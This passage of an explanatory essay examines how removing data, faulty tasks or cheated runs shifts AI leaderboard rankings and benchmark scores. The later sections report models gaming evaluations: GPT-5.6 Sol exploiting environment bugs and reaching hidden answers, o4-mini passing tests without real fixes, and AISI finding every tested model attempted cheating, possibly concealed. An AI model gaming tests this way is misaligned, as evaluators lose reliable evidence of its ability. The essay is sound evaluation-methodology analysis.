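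All these methods search for a set that reverses the conclusion. To show that no small set can do so, an analyst needs a proven lower limit on the number of removals. Two lines of work approach this for the sign of a coefficient in least squares regression:

- Moitra and Rohatgi's NetApprox algorithm allows the removal of fractions of an observation. It selects a finite set of possible coefficients and, for each, calculates the least data whose removal would bring the coefficient of interest to zero. The running time rises steeply with the number of inputs.
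- Freund and Hopkins give the same kind of problem to an exact optimization program, in one version with fractions and in another with whole observations only.

Removing whole observations is a special case of removing fractions of observations, so a proven minimum for fractions is also a lower limit for whole observations. If an analyst proves that reversing a conclusion requires removing at least 2% of the data, no cleaning rule that removes less could have caused a reversal. The two methods are less reliable for choosing which points to remove, and Huang, Burt and colleagues found that both could miss reversals when used this way.

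The approximation can fail in a different way when the model is complex. Broderick and colleagues combined seven studies of small loans in one model and tried to lower its estimate of how much the effect varied between countries by removing data. The estimate was −2.3 on a logarithmic scale, and the approximation predicted that removing a chosen 0.5% of the data would lower it to −4.1. When they refitted the model without those data, the estimate rose to −0.2. The estimated variation was already close to zero, which it cannot fall below, and a linear approximation is unreliable near such a limit.

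For a plain pass rate, the analyst can find the smallest reversing set exactly by counting, as in the two elections.

### From a single estimate to a ranking

A rank has no useful derivative, because it stays the same until one item overtakes another and then jumps. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) faced this problem when they ranked gene sets, which are groups of genes with a shared biological function, in *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* They compared cells from healthy people and from people with ulcerative colitis. Removing fewer than 1% or 2% of the cells, depending on the list, could change at least half of the top ten gene sets. Removing a single cell out of more than 1,000 could change two or three of them.

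Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, adapted the approximation to leaderboards that use the Bradley–Terry model to turn votes into scores. They reduce the ranking to a series of pairs. The group of models in the top *k* places changes only if a model inside the group falls below a model outside it, so with *M* models there are at most *k*(*M* − *k*) pairs to check. The method starts with the pair whose scores are closest:

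1. Calculate the influence of every vote on the gap between the two scores, including votes that involve other models.
2. Remove the allowed number of votes that do most to hold the gap open.
3. Fit the leaderboard again and check whether the two models have changed places.
4. If they have, stop. Otherwise, move on to the pair with the next smallest gap.

Checking the top place and the top five on a dataset of about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on an ordinary laptop. Every reported reversal held when the researchers refitted the leaderboard.

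The table gives the number of removals that changed the leader. It also gives the number that changed which models were in first place under a more cautious ranking. That ranking places one model below another only if their confidence intervals do not overlap, so several models can share first place. The intervals come from the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly redrawing the votes at random.

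| Dataset and judge | Votes or games | Removals that changed the leader | Removals that changed the bootstrap first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.015%) | – |
| Chatbot Arena, AI model | 49,938 | 9 (0.018%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena, human | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| Webdev Arena, human | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
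| Search Arena, human | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench, AI model | 2,400 | 40 (1.7%) | 40 (1.7%) |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 (2.2%) | – |
| MT-bench, human | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

(The paper prints 4.00% for the bootstrap ranking of MT-bench with an AI judge, but 40 of 2,400 is 1.67%.)

The figure of two votes comes from historical Chatbot Arena data, in which two preview versions of GPT-4 hold the top two places. It does not describe the present leaderboard.

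The Chatbot Arena result is also less surprising than it looks, because the top two models were effectively tied, like the candidates in the election with 1,000 votes. When Huang, Shen and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials. Removing a random 1% of the data usually shifts an estimate by only about a tenth of its standard error, so the lead must have been smaller than that. The ordinary standard error would have been enough to reveal the tie.

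The other leaderboards are better evidence that worst-case removal finds fragility that random removal misses. In all of them, the leader stayed first after each of 100 random removals of 1% of the data. Removing 61 chosen votes changed the leader of Search Arena, although none of the random removals of about 245 votes did.

The bootstrap rankings allow for sampling error, yet removing less than 1% of the votes still changed them for four of the seven AI datasets. In Chatbot Arena with human judges, Vision Arena and Search Arena, another model joined the group in first place rather than becoming the outright leader. This is also why Search Arena could need fewer removals under the more cautious bootstrap ranking, since it takes fewer to make two models' intervals overlap than to make one model overtake another.

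Neither human nor AI judges produced consistently more robust rankings. In Chatbot Arena, removing three human votes or nine AI votes was enough to change the top five, while changing the top three required removing 29 human votes or 24 AI votes. In MT-bench, the AI judge's rankings were less robust than the human ones.

MT-bench was the only AI benchmark whose top-ranked model stayed first when 1% of the votes were removed. It uses 80 carefully designed questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang, Shen and colleagues think the questions and the expert judges probably explain its robustness. That is plausible, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and the study does not separate the effect of vote quality from the effect of the size of the gaps between models.

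A wider gap between the top models makes the leader harder to displace. After every Chatbot Arena vote involving the second-placed model was deleted, changing the leader required removing 38 more votes instead of two. Doing the same for the models in second to fifth place raised the number to 63, still only about 0.1% of the original votes. The basketball result suggests that close competition can make a ranking fragile even when the outcomes are not a matter of taste.

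### The two decisive votes

The two votes that decided first place in Chatbot Arena were both surprising losses by a GPT-4 preview to much weaker models. One user asked how to make Python classes that others could install and preferred Vicuna-13b's answer. The other, a student, wanted ideas for C++ projects and preferred Stripedhyena-nous-7b's answer. The paper is inconsistent about which GPT-4 preview was originally first. Its appendix shows GPT-4-0125-preview losing both votes. Removing a model's losses raises its score, so that model must have started second.

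Upsets have so much influence because a vote, like a preference pair, pulls on the scores in proportion to its residual, the gap between the actual result and the predicted probability. If a strong competitor has a 90% chance of beating a weak one, a loss pulls the strong competitor's score down nine times as hard as a win pushes it up. A rule that removes badly fitting votes would therefore remove these two votes early.

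It is unclear whether that would be a correction. Huang, Shen and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, and it preferred the GPT-4 preview's both times. Vicuna's answer breaks off mid-word. But the users may have wanted something shorter or simpler, and a newer GPT model is not an independent judge of an older one.

The influence of the two votes also doesn't depend on what was said in the conversations, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the names of the competitors and the result. Any other loss by the same model to the same opponent would have had the same effect. Reading the two conversations might show that someone misclicked, but it can't show that the ranking depended on misclicks.

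### Does the worst case matter if nobody would choose it?

One objection is that nobody cleans data by searching for the most damaging set to remove. A server crash is unlikely to delete exactly the 61 votes that keep a model in first place, and the random removals suggest that losing that many votes by accident would usually be harmless.

Broderick and colleagues reply that a sample rarely differs from the population of interest only at random. Some people refuse to answer or cannot be found, and the people affected by a later policy differ from those in the study. If a conclusion depends on 15 households, even small differences like these could matter. They recommend that researchers trust such results less in slightly different populations, not that they discard them.

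The objection is also weaker for rules that remove surprising data. Influence depends partly on the residual, so a filter for large residuals tends to select influential points even if nobody intends it to. It still falls short of the worst case because it removes surprising points on both sides. In Chatbot Arena, such a filter would delete upsets suffered by both GPT-4 previews, and their order would change only if the second-placed model gained enough more than the leader to close the gap. The lead is worth only two upsets, so a small difference in their gains would be enough.

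A fragile result can still be unbiased, as in the million-vote election, which A really did win. The search can also make a wrong result look robust if the damage came from data that were already missing. In the earlier safety evaluation, with 5 failures in 980 kept runs, reversing the claim of "below 1%" by deletion would mean removing 480 successful runs, or 49% of the data. Yet five failures among the 20 runs the evaluator had already excluded would have been enough to overturn it. Because the search covers only the data the analyst still has, evaluators should run it on the full record before they exclude anything.

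A failed search doesn't show that a result is safe, because the approximation can miss influential sets. A successful search gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest set that reverses the result. Removing the 61 votes in Search Arena changes its leader, but a better search might find 40 votes that would also change it. If the operators planned to delete 50 suspicious votes, they couldn't conclude from the figure of 61 that the leader would stay the same. They would have to refit the leaderboard without those 50 votes, or prove that removing any 50 votes couldn't change the leader.

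## Removing faulty tasks from a benchmark

Some benchmark tasks have wrong answer keys, contradictory instructions or tests that reject correct work, and maintainers who find such tasks often delete them. Deleting them improves the benchmark if the fault is visible in the task itself and the maintainers searched for faults in the same way whether models passed or failed. If they searched only the tasks that models failed, the new score can be too high even though every deleted task was broken.

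### Faults in the task itself

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example of a faulty question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images. The question shows a painting and asks whether the artist made it for a royal palace, a religious institution, a private home or a civic building. The answer key gives the palace, but the painting is Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, which he made for a convent in Florence. An art historian could show that the key is wrong without knowing how any model answered.

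Suppose a model scores *S* on the full benchmark and *r* on the tasks that the maintainers delete, and *e* is the exclusion share. Its score then changes by

*e*(*S* − *r*) / (1 − *e*)

Deleting tasks raises a model's score whenever the model did worse on those tasks than on the benchmark as a whole. This can happen with faulty tasks that reject correct answers, but also with sound tasks that are hard, so a higher score is no evidence that the deleted tasks were faulty. If two models are compared, the leader falls behind only if its lead on the deleted tasks, counted in tasks passed, is larger than its lead on the whole benchmark.

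Deleting tasks can change what a benchmark measures, even when the deletions are justified. Wang and colleagues found that faults were more common in tasks with complicated environments or grading, so deleting the faulty tasks leaves a simpler benchmark. Repairing them, where possible, avoids this.

### Auditing only the failures

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real problem reports in open-source software. OpenAI released it in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described a second review. It covered the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, had serious faults:

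- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

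The 59.4% applies to the audited tasks. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the audit gives no fault rate for the 362 tasks it didn't cover.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores instead of deleting the 82 tasks. If it had deleted them, the effect on a model's score would have depended on how many the model had passed. The table starts from 80.9%, the best score at the time.

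| Passes among the 82 deleted tasks | Score on the other 418 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.8% | +15.9 points |
| 31 | 89.4% | +8.5 points |
| 82 | 77.2% | −3.7 points |

The top row shows the most that the deletion could add. That figure is probably too high, because OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible, and deleting a task that the model solved removes a pass. In one of the 31, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes a remark that the parameter may have been introduced in a particular version of the software, so the model apparently learned about it in training.

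The choice of which tasks to audit can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each pass 350 of the 500 tasks, and the auditors check only the tasks that the first model failed. They delete 82 faulty tasks, 30 of which the second model had passed. The first model's score rises to 83.7% and the second's to 76.6%, so the first model now leads by seven points instead of tying. There may be just as many faulty tasks that only the second model failed, but the auditors didn't check those.

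### Why lenient tests escape

An audit of failures can find tests so strict that they reject correct solutions, but it misses tests so lenient that they accept incomplete ones, because those solutions are recorded as passes.

Wang and colleagues describe a lenient grader in Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The task asks for three researchers who match a user's profile, but the grader checks only two names, using common Chinese surnames and given names. An answer with two unrelated people of the right names and any third entry would pass. (The human reviewer of this finding agreed with it only in part.)

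Deleting lenient tasks doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, but 40 of those passes are incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted. Suppose it also fails all 82 tasks whose tests are too strict.

- An audit of the failures deletes the 82 and reports 400/418, or 95.7%.
- An audit of every task deletes all 122 and reports 360/378, or 95.2%.
- If the auditors delete the 82 but repair the weak tests and grade the 40 solutions again, the score is 360/418, or 86.1%.

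Deleting the lenient tasks barely lowers the score, because it discards 40 failures along with the tests that had hidden them.

OpenAI's next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, did look for lenient tests. It examined SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken, while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

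By then, the best pass rate on the 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Removing the engineers' 249 tasks leaves only 482, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. We can't tell from the totals whether those passes came from weak tests, memory or good guesses. With all 249 removed, the model's score could be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

### An audit of 168 benchmarks

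Auditors can avoid the bias of looking only at failures by examining every task. This used to be expensive, but Wang and colleagues put the cost of an automated audit at roughly $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500. In their audit, an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 reads a task's instructions, environment and grading code. It then judges whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given only the instructions, could reliably write a solution that passes the tests. A fault is major if missing or misleading information makes this almost impossible, or if the tests check the wrong thing. A task that is clear but very difficult counts as sound.

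The researchers applied this to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged major faults in 25.7% of them. The share was 13.2% in mathematics, 14.1% in coding and 42.2% in safety and alignment. About half the problems in safety and alignment were with grading, such as unreliable AI judges.

The safety figure averages benchmarks with very different shares of flagged tasks. The auditor flagged 8 of 110 tasks in OS-Harm and 12 of 150 in DeceptionBench, but 176 of 200 in SeCodePLT and 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards. A rate near 100% suggests a problem with the whole benchmark or with the way the auditor read it, and deleting individual tasks wouldn't fix either problem.

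Auditors also disagree about how much of a benchmark is faulty. For SWE-Bench Pro, their counts would give very different exclusion shares:

| Audit of the 731 tasks | Tasks judged faulty | Exclusion share |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, major faults | 85 | 11.6% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, major and minor faults | 227 | 31.1% |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 | 34.1% |

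### Scores and ranks after removal

Wang and colleagues recalculated public leaderboards after removing the tasks flagged by a second version of the audit, which also uses records of agents' attempts. Average scores rose on all five benchmarks they checked. The table shows three entries from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

| Entry | All tasks | Without major faults | Without major or minor faults |
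|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% (1st) | 84.1% (1st) | 90.8% (1st) |
| EPAM Developer Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% (5th) | 81.3% (7th) | 87.5% (13th) |
| Warp | 75.6% (11th) | 79.7% (15th) | 88.3% (4th) |

The leader's score could rise this far only if the researchers removed at least 29 tasks under the narrower rule and at least 64 under the broader one. The leader stays in first place under both rules. Warp falls four places under one rule and climbs seven under the other, so a developer could choose the severity threshold that suited its product. These moves exaggerate the differences in performance, since only 0.8 points, or three or four tasks, separate 4th place from 15th under the broader rule.

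Reading the agents' attempts helps the auditor find faults that appear only when a task runs, such as a missing tool. But the attempts also show which tasks the agents failed, and the auditor may look harder for faults in those tasks. Wang and colleagues checked whether the auditor flagged only failed tasks, and found that it flagged many passed tasks too. It could still be too quick to flag failed tasks, so a stricter test would compare how often it wrongly flags sound tasks after a pass and after a failure.

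### False flags

Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings from the version that reads only the task. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. With a sample this small, the true rate of full agreement could plausibly be from 60% to 83%. None of the 12 benchmarks in the sample came from the safety and alignment group, so this check does not directly test the 42.2% figure. Agreement was higher for the version that also reads agents' attempts, at 92% of 25 findings on SWE-bench Verified.

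One rejected finding concerned a Toolathlon task about the history of AI models. The auditor thought the grader accepted only an unofficial source for one entry, which would contradict the task's rules, but the reviewer disagreed.

A maintainer who deleted every flagged task would therefore delete some good ones. Suppose the auditor flags 257 of 1,000 tasks, finds every real fault, and is right about 73% of the tasks it flags. It then deletes about 188 faulty tasks and 69 sound ones. If a model passes 60% of all the sound tasks, its score on the remaining 743 depends on which 69 were lost:

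- If they were typical, the score is still 60%.
- If the model had failed all 69, the score is 65.6%.
- If it had passed all 69, the score is 56.3%.

The upward error seems more likely in practice because a hard task is easier to mistake for an unfair one, although Wang and colleagues designed their severity scale to separate the two. A maintainer could limit the damage by having a human review each flagged task and deleting it only if the reviewer confirms the fault without seeing the results.

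An audit can also miss faults. Wang and colleagues counted 21 separate issues in the repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, independently proposed. Their own auditor had fully identified 14 of these. A cleaned benchmark may therefore contain fewer good tasks and more bad ones than its maintainers think.

Wang and colleagues recognize that developers could use the flags selectively to inflate their scores. They publish every finding with its evidence and report scores under stated rules for removing tasks, instead of offering an official "cleaned" leaderboard.

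### Leads that depend on a few datasets

Many benchmarks average a model's results over several subjects or datasets, and a lead in the average may come from only a few of them. Oh (2026), in *Position*, tested this on ten leaderboards covering language, speech, images, video, tables and time series. For each pair among the top models (20 on most leaderboards), Oh asked whether the one with the better average also passed three tests:

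1. **Size.** The average advantage divided by its standard deviation across datasets must be more than 0.2.
2. **Consistency.** The model must win on more than 60% of the datasets.
3. **Stability.** Reversing the order must require the removal of more than 20% of the datasets.

Oh calls the share of datasets in the third test a breakdown point. Unlike the classical version, it involves removing data instead of corrupting them, and a change in ranking counts as the breakdown.

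Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points on one of ten datasets and loses by 0.5 on each of the other nine. A's average lead is 0.55 points, and removing the dataset that A won puts B ahead, so Oh's breakdown point is 10%. If A instead wins by 0.3 points on every dataset, its average lead is smaller, but no removal can reverse it. For scores with no upper or lower limit, the classical breakdown point of the average is 10% in both cases.

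For this reason, the 20% threshold doesn't automatically carry over from robust statistics, where Oh found it. Its meaning also changes with the number of datasets. On a leaderboard with eight datasets, a pair fails if removing one is enough, while on MMLU, which has 57 subjects, it fails if removing 11 is enough.

At least one test failed in about 52% of the 1,702 pairs across the ten leaderboards. The rate ranged from 39% on the MMLU leaderboard, the most stable, to 75% on the least stable, which compares forecasting models by squared error. The stability test alone failed in 32% to 75% of pairs, depending on the leaderboard.

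Failure rates stayed about the same when Oh sampled anywhere from 7 to 57 MMLU subjects. That fits the earlier result for individual observations, where a larger sample didn't increase the share of data needed to reverse a conclusion. The failure rate did depend on the metric. With the same forecasting models and datasets, 62% of pairs failed at least one test under absolute error, compared with 75% under squared error, which lets one badly predicted dataset dominate the average.

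A ranking that fails the test can still be correct. Someone who cares only about the average over those particular datasets can accept a lead that comes from one of them. Oh objects to calling a model with such a lead "state of the art" because readers will take that to mean it is better on most tasks.

### Near ties after half the questions are gone

Deleting questions can reverse a close ranking by chance alone, so a study of deletion needs a comparison with random deletion. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) make this comparison. They study questions that favour some model families, such as Llama or Qwen, over others with similar estimated ability. Psychologists call this pattern differential item functioning (DIF).

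Their procedure has four main steps:

1. Divide the models into two halves, so that all the models from one owner are in the same half.
2. Use the first half to estimate how strongly each question favours particular families.
3. Within groups of questions on the same subject and of similar difficulty, keep the 50% with the smallest family differences, and weight them so that each group counts as much as before.
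4. Score the models in the other half on the kept questions, then swap the halves and repeat.

For comparison, Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random subsets with the same number of questions from each group. The table covers pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed by the DIF rule | Reversed by random deletion (median) |
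|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The last column shows how fragile the near ties already were. In the first four benchmarks, the DIF rule reversed 17 to 29 percentage points more of them than chance, so it mattered which questions were removed as well as how many. The excess was smaller, between 7.5 and 23.1 points, when Zheng and Yang estimated ability with a different statistical model. On WinoGrande, the rule reversed no more near ties than chance, so the 33.8% is not evidence that the choice of questions mattered there.

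Removing half the questions left most of the ranking intact, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all model pairs from different families changed order. Removing that many was therefore acceptable for separating strong models from weak ones, but not for deciding between two models half a point apart.

Zheng and Yang don't recommend deleting the questions that favour particular families. Two AI annotators compared 250 of these questions with similar ones that had smaller family differences, and found no difference in content that both could confirm. The questions may test real skills that only some families have. A statistical screen can help a maintainer choose which questions to check, but these have so far shown only an unusual pattern of answers, not a fault that anyone could verify, like the one in the painting question.

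### A safety ranking that survived

Some conclusions hold even when any one part of the benchmark is removed. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared language models as content moderators, using a combination of seven safety benchmarks with about 200 items each. Removing any one of the seven did not change the order of the five ranked models, either on overall quality or on their tendency to flag too much or too little.

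The gaps between the models explain much of this. The closest two had quality scores of 0.824 and 0.793. If the score is a plain average over the seven benchmarks, removing one would reverse their order only if the leader were ahead by more than 0.21 on that benchmark. The finding about the direction of errors has an even wider margin, because Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful content.

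Leaving out one benchmark at a time tests only seven deletions. It doesn't show what would happen if someone deleted the items whose removal would do the most damage, chosen from all seven benchmarks. The claim about which model came first also depends on the exclusion of Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 0.863, higher than the leader. Hu left it out of the ranking because its runs mixed two levels of numerical precision, a reason unrelated to its score.

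### Scores before and after a revision

The maintainers of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, repaired most of its faulty tasks. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that human reviewers would check them before any rescoring. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the revision of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338 problems in the set.

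According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems (39%) and removed 12 (3.4%). In Tier 4, the hardest group, it removed 7 of 50 problems and corrected another 12.

Suppose a model had solved 20 of the original 50 problems, or 40%, and all 20 were among the 31 that Epoch left unchanged. Removing the seven raises its score to 20/43, or 46.5%, although its answers are the same. If it also solves six of the 12 corrected problems, its score rises to 60.5%. A newer model that scores 60.5% on the revised set would appear to be about 20 points ahead of the old result, even though the two models perform equally well. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcement, says that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. Anyone who compared old scores with new ones would mistake that rise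 for progress.

Corrections can also depend on the results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that after an earlier fix to one problem statement, Epoch re-ran the problem only for models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. This saved money and probably changed little, since weaker models were unlikely to solve it. But it gave only the stronger models a second chance at the problem, which was worth two percentage points on a 50-problem benchmark.

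The safest way to compare models is to score them all on the whole revised set. If an old model is no longer available, evaluators can still compare its recorded answers with a new model's on the 203 problems that Epoch neither corrected nor removed. That comparison covers only 58% of the original benchmark and doesn't measure performance on the problems that needed repair.

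## Removing runs because of how the model behaved

When an evaluator removes runs because the model cheated, refused, crashed the machine or noticed the test, each model's behaviour determines which of its runs count. Two models that took the same test can then be scored on different tasks. Deleting a broken task doesn't cause this problem, because the task is broken for every model and maintainers remove it from all the scores.

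Suppose two models, when they work honestly, each solve 90% of 50 easy tasks and 30% of 50 hard ones, so both score 60%. If the maintainers delete 40 typical hard tasks, both models score 80% on the remaining 60. But if the maintainers keep those 40 tasks, the second model cheats on them, and the evaluator discards only the cheated runs, the second model scores 80% while the first still scores 60%, a 20-point gap caused by the exclusion rule.

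### The 50% time horizon

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had to decide what to do with runs in which the model cheated. METR's headline measure, the 50% time horizon, is the time a skilled person needs for tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

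METR's 228 tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. The model attempts each one several times, and every attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50%. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the recorded passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. It computes the confidence interval by bootstrapping over task families, tasks and attempts.

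A strong model's time horizon depends on very few tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) removed the 34 tasks whose solutions are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7.2, mainly because the model had done very well on a group of five machine-learning tasks.

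### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, the model got hold of hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

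| Treatment of cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The first method puts GPT-5.6 Sol slightly below Claude Opus 4.6, and the other two put it far above. An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such different figures. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 runs on two-hour tasks without cheating. In 100 runs on 16-hour tasks, it passes 10 and fails 30 without cheating, and passes the other 60 by cheating. The curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can go exactly through both pass rates.

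| Treatment of the 60 cheated runs | Pass rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 10% | 4.5 hours |
| Discard | 25% | 6.4 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | 420 hours |

In the last row, the pass rate falls so slowly between two-hour and 16-hour tasks that the curve doesn't reach 50% until far beyond the longest task. The 420-hour figure is therefore an extrapolation, as is METR's figure of over 270 hours.

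Discarding runs can also force the evaluator to extend the curve beyond the remaining data. A task still has data if the model cheated in only some of its runs, but it drops out if the model cheated in all of them. METR reports that it lost all its data for several informative long tasks this way.

Suppose the invented evaluator loses every run on the 16-hour tasks and is left with the two-hour tasks and some 30-minute ones, and the model passes 90% of its runs on the 30-minute tasks. The time horizon is then 21 hours if the model passes 80% of its runs on the two-hour tasks, 8 hours if it passes 75%, and about 360 hours if it passes 85%. Sampling error on 100 runs is large enough to cover that whole range. METR's upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, probably arose in a similar way. It is a sign that the remaining runs barely constrain the curve, and isn't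 a plausible estimate of the model's ability.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, because the result depends so heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. It flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. A cheated run that they miss counts as a success, however METR treats the ones it detects. If reviewers in the invented example miss 10 of the 60 cheated runs, the horizon rises from 4.5 to 5.7 hours when the evaluator marks the detected ones as failures. It rises from 6.4 to 10 hours when the evaluator discards them. Discarding is more sensitive to missed cheating here because fewer runs remain, so each missed one has a larger effect on the result.

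METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based that judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### What each treatment measures

Counting cheated runs as failures measures how well the model completes tasks within the rules. A tendency to break the rules lowers the score, which is reasonable if the question is whether to trust the model with work. But the score may understate the model's ability to solve tasks without cheating, since it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on.

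Discarding the runs in which the model cheated means measuring its performance only on the rest. As in the coding evaluation with five pass rates, this overstates the model's ability if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

Counting the runs as successes measures the ability to obtain a passing score by any means. A security team might want to know that, but the time horizon measures it poorly, because a shortcut that would take a person ten minutes gets the same credit as 16 hours of proper work.

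For a plain pass rate, the first and last treatments give lower and upper limits on honest ability, like the worst-case bounds on a failure rate. These limits may not hold for a time horizon. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The original failures on very short tasks had made the curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. If a strong model cheats mainly on short tasks, marking those runs as failures could therefore raise its time horizon.

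Marking a run as a failure is also unfair if nobody told the model the rule it broke. CAISI found that it had not told models they couldn't look up solutions online for one cybersecurity benchmark, and that it had banned research it considered legitimate for another. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

The share of runs excluded also depends on whether failed attempts count as cheating. CAISI searched its old evaluation logs and found that o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by writing code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. Choosing among the three treatments would change its score by about one point at most. But on a set of 40 security challenges, every model tried to guess the answer at least once, and some did so in most of their runs, though no guess worked. An evaluator who discarded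 every run with an attempt to cheat would lose most of the runs from the models that guessed that often, including many ordinary failures.

*Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, from The Decoder, suggests that failed and detected attempts to cheat are common elsewhere too. The institute, AISI, reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability evaluations. It believes no model has cheated undetected in those results, but warns that more capable models may try harder to conceal what they do.

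### Choosing a strategy before the test

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients in a trial stop taking a drug, start taking another or die before the final measurement. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US edition of an international guideline, calls these *intercurrent events*. They happen after treatment starts and affect what the planned measurements mean or whether they exist at all. The guideline asks researchers to decide how to handle each kind of event when they define the estimand, before they design the trial. It describes five strategies, all of which have a rough equivalent for cheating:

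| Strategy | In a drug trial | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the final measurement whether or not the patient took extra medication | Use the recorded score whether or not the model cheated |
| Composite variable | Count stopping because of side effects as a treatment failure | Count cheating as a failure |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result if extra medication had been unavailable | Estimate the score if the shortcut had been unavailable |
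| While on treatment | Use the measurements from before the event | Score the work done before the model cheated |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would be able to tolerate the drug | Compare models only on tasks where neither would cheat |

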